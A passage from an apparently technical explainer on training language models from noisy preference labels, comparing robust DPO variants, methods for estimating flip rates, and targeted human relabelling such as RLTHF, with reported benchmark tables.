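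In their first experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences and scored the reviews. The average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Plain DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. By the formula for close pairs, 10,000 labels with 40% flips hold about as much information as 400 clean ones. That was apparently enough for this easy task, but the same number of labels may be too few for the corrected loss to work well on harder tasks.

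When the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used PPO, smoothing did help. The average reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss.

### Reducing the influence of suspect pairs

Dr. DPO, short for Distributionally Robustifying DPO, doesn't need a flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replaced the average loss with

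$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\sigma(\Delta)}{\beta'}\right)\right].$$

In effect, the method multiplies each pair's ordinary DPO update by a weight proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)^{1/\beta'}$. At the default setting, $\beta' = 1$, this is the probability the policy assigns to the label being right. A smaller $\beta'$ further reduces the influence of pairs whose labels contradict the policy. The weights therefore favor the pairs that the policy already fits best, although Wu and colleagues present the method as protection against worst-case data. Favoring these pairs is sensible if most labels are right and the errors are random. But if annotators share a mistake and the policy learns it, the weighting reduces the influence of the few correct labels that could correct it.

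Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, proposed a loss called UDPO. It is equivalent, apart from a constant, to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where the expression in brackets is the probability of the observed label if a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss two years earlier and rejected it as biased. The two papers mean different things by bias. The average value of this loss is not the same as the DPO loss on clean labels, but with the right flip rate and enough data, it does lead to the right policy.

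To see how the losses differ, suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random and the policy already puts the better answer 2 points ahead on every pair. The table shows how strongly each label pulls the policy towards the labeled winner. The last column averages these pulls, counting those from wrong labels as negative.

| Loss | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Average pull towards the better answer |
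|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| Dr. DPO ($\beta' = 1$) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| UDPO | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Plain DPO, clean labels | 0.12 | no flipped labels | 0.12 |

With plain DPO, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones at this point, so training reduces the policy's lead. Robust DPO increases the effect of both kinds of label, and because correct labels are more common, the average update is correct. Dr. DPO and UDPO mainly reduce the effect of the wrong labels. Robust DPO's larger updates could be a disadvantage with little data, because a policy that memorizes individual pairs will also memorize the mislabeled ones faster.

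### How much the losses help

Wu and colleagues tested the methods on HH-RLHF with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was also used in earlier experiments. Accuracy is again the share of test pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks correctly. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's preferred answer.

| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
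|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 63.63% | 61.28% | 55.23% | 54.36% | 49.00% |
| Robust DPO | 64.37% | 62.53% | 57.11% | 52.15% | 53.54% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22% | 64.19% | 58.83% | 56.67% | 61.65% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, plain DPO kept 38% of its gain over chance, robust DPO 49% and Dr. DPO 54%. All three lost about half of their gain or more, as one would expect if flips destroy information that no loss function can recover. Dr. DPO's win rate, however, rose by five points at the same flip rate. More wrong labels shouldn't improve the answers, so win rates probably vary considerably between training runs.

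In a July 2026 comparison using newer models, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on the helpful part of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, the Reddit summaries. The table shows how often, on 1,000 test prompts per dataset, GPT-5 preferred the trained Llama model's answers to those of the same model after SFT only. Results marked "No added flips" use the original labels, including their errors. IPO is the variant of DPO with a squared loss.

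| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, no added flips | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
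| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

Conservative DPO did no better than plain DPO, as the calculation above would suggest. The flips hurt robust DPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO much less. As added flips rose from 0 to 40%, plain DPO fell by about 16 points on both datasets, while robust DPO fell by 4 on HH and 9 on TL;DR. IPO fell by only 6 points on HH, but by 17 on TL;DR, slightly more than plain DPO.

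But correcting for flips can't explain all of the advantage. On TL;DR, IPO beat plain DPO by 14 points before anyone flipped a label, and IPO doesn't correct for flips. Plain DPO may have become overconfident during its three passes over the data, so that almost any loss that restrained it would have looked good. The ranking of the methods also varies between experiments. In Wu and colleagues' experiment without added flips, IPO and robust DPO both had lower win rates than plain DPO. Each of the three papers reports the best results for its own method, so the small differences between corrected losses aren't a good basis for choosing one.

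The same study allows a direct comparison of better labels with a better loss. The baseline in the next table is the Llama model trained with the plain loss and 40% of the labels flipped. The table shows how many points the win rate gained when only 20% of the labels were flipped, and when the labels stayed the same but the loss changed. The reward models picked the best of 20 answers from the SFT model.

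| Change | Policy, HH | Policy, TL;DR | Reward model, HH | Reward model, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flips instead of 40%, plain loss | 10.6 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Robust loss, still 40% flips | 14.6 | 21.2 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| Unbiased loss, still 40% flips | 15.8 | 21.1 | 2.9 | 8.4 |

For policies trained directly on the preference pairs, changing the loss helped more than removing half of the label flips. For reward models, the robust loss made little difference, and cleaner labels were the safer choice. One likely reason is that picking the best of 20 answers depends only on the order of their scores. Random flips mostly shrink the gaps between scores, and a loss that restores those gaps doesn't change which answer ranks first.

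The unbiased loss was more useful in full reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps does matter. With Qwen-3-1.7B and 40% of HH labels flipped, it raised the final policy's win rate from 48.5% to 56.5%. The plain loss reached 54.0% with 20% of labels flipped.

Some of these gains may be smaller than GPT-5's judgments suggest. Three people judged 100 of the Qwen model's answers at the 40% flip rate, and their win rates were 62.6% for plain DPO and 67.6% for UDPO, a gap of 5 points. GPT-5's judgments on the same prompts gave a gap of 9 points.

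Nearly all the results come from labels flipped at random. An exception is an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who made flips more likely on pairs to which a reward model gave similar scores. With 40% of labels flipped on average, the Qwen model's win rate was 56.4% with plain DPO, 63.7% with robust DPO and 68.0% with UDPO. But errors on close pairs are relatively harmless, and a bias that annotators share is much harder to correct. Suppose 60% of annotators choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one. Plain DPO learns a 60% preference for the wrong answer. Robust DPO, if it assumes that 20% of labels were flipped at random, corrects for those flips and raises this preference to 67%.

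### Choosing the flip rate

Robust DPO and UDPO both need a flip rate that nobody knows. If a share $p$ of the labels favors an answer and the developer assumes the rate $\hat\varepsilon$, both methods aim for the preference probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{p - \frac12}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

Take again the pair on which 90% of clean labels would agree, with 20% of labels flipped.

| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference |
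|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% (correct) | 90% |
| 25% | 98% |
| 30% | No limit |

At 30%, the formula gives a value above 100%, and the policy can always lower its average loss by widening the gap further. An estimate that is too low corrects only part of the distortion, and an estimate that is too high makes the policy overconfident.

Wang and colleagues argue that a high estimate of the flip rate is harmless with UDPO, and they recommend a setting equivalent to assuming that 44% of labels are flipped. Their proof assumes that every pair has one answer everybody would prefer if nobody made mistakes. This is reasonable for a drug dose but not for the gold and silver necklaces. If more than about 56% of labels favor one necklace, the loss treats that preference as certain and everyone else's choice as an error, so its robustness to mistakes can make it especially likely to discard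 minority preferences.

Most researchers choose the assumed noise rate by trying several values. On HH-RLHF, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried 10, 20, 30 and 40% and found that 10% gave the best accuracy on the original test labels. With that setting and Llama 2, robust DPO improved the win rate over the SFT model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO. Other researchers believe at least a quarter of the dataset's labels are wrong, so the best setting is evidently not an estimate of the actual noise rate. If the test labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, tuning on them can favor a policy that reproduces those errors.

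An audit is more direct, and it would also help SelectiveRM, which has to determine how much of the data to ignore. If experts relabel 400 randomly chosen pairs and contradict a quarter of the labels, the estimated flip rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But the experts' mistakes inflate the estimate. If crowd workers err on 25% of pairs and experts on 10%, independently of one another, they will disagree on 30%. A developer who uses 30% as the flip rate will train the policy to treat a 90% preference as a certainty. The developer can avoid this by solving the two-annotator formula from the first section for the crowd workers' error rate, which requires knowing how often two experts agree.

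### Checking only the doubtful labels

Using a single flip rate means assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. If a developer can tell which labels are doubtful, people need to check only those. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o as the first annotator and people as the second.

1. GPT-4o labels the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
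2. They sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice. At the bottom are pairs on which it prefers the other answer.
3. They reverse the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone, and send the next ones up to human annotators.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, together with the labels that had the strongest support. Then they sort the pairs again.

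The method uses gaps between scores to find doubtful pairs, as the confidence filter described earlier does, but it sends those pairs to people instead of discarding them. The researchers ran it on a quarter of each dataset, used the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset, and then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the DPO-trained model's answer to the SFT model's.

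| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, suspect labels reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, as published | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF and the version with random pairs both used human labels for 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% of those in TL;DR. Compared with labeling every pair, RLTHF used 93 to 94% fewer human labels and had a win rate about 2 points higher.

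Random checking is inefficient because most checks confirm a correct label. On HH-RLHF test pairs, GPT-4o disagreed with the reference labels about 25% of the time, so replacing a random 6% of its labels would correct only 1.5% of the dataset. Even if people had checked only wrong labels, 19% of the dataset would have stayed wrong. Yet the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%, so it must have applied what it learned from the corrections to similar pairs.

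The human labels didn't achieve this alone. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF reached 87.7% after five rounds. It reached only 75.8% when the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out the doubtful machine labels, and it stayed at 75.7% without human labels. A few thousand corrections seem to have little effect while the errors they are meant to correct remain in the training data.

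The last two rows of the table show the effect of correcting labels without any new human work. Using the method from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the published human labels, then reversed every label that contradicted the model's prediction (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). The win rate rose by 4.7 points on HH-RLHF, clearly more than chance with 4,000 test prompts, and by 0.8 points on TL;DR, which could be chance. As before, the improvement may come partly from replacing unusual preferences with common ones.

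That correction also complicates RLTHF's main result, because the researchers used the reversed labels as the ground truth in all their experiments. They recruited no new annotators. When the method needed a human label, they supplied a published one that a reward model had already made consistent with the rest of the data. Real people would probably make more mistakes, particularly on the difficult pairs that RLTHF selects. If they erred on 40% of these, each label would be worth only 0.04 clean ones. The experiment is good evidence for checking doubtful pairs first, but the saving of 93 to 94% depends on annotators judging them accurately, so experts' time may be best spent on these pairs.

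*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) applies a similar division of labor on a far larger scale. People verified a small part of the labels, and language models used these to guide their curation of a pool of 40 million pairs. The team trained eight reward models, with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million of these pairs and reports leading results on seven benchmarks. Based on its experiments, the team attributes the results to the curation as well as the amount of data. The benchmarks compare these models with other teams' models, not with models trained on the same pairs labeled entirely by people, so the results don't measure how much human labeling the method saves, as RLTHF's do.

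Like the noise detector described earlier, RLTHF can miss a recurring mistake. If GPT-4o keeps making the same mistake, the wrong labels rise to the top of the list, where nobody corrects them. As a safeguard, RLTHF shows people a sample from the top, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs from HH-RLHF. If 2% of the pairs at the top contained the same mistake, people would see about three of them.

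A small set of clean labels, on pairs chosen regardless of the reward model's uncertainty, offers better protection. CleanRM, by Pan, Yang and colleagues, relies on such a set. Experts are a natural choice to supply these labels because more accurate labels are more useful. Among 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, a mistake affecting 2% of the data would appear about 40 times, often enough for an expert to notice the pattern.
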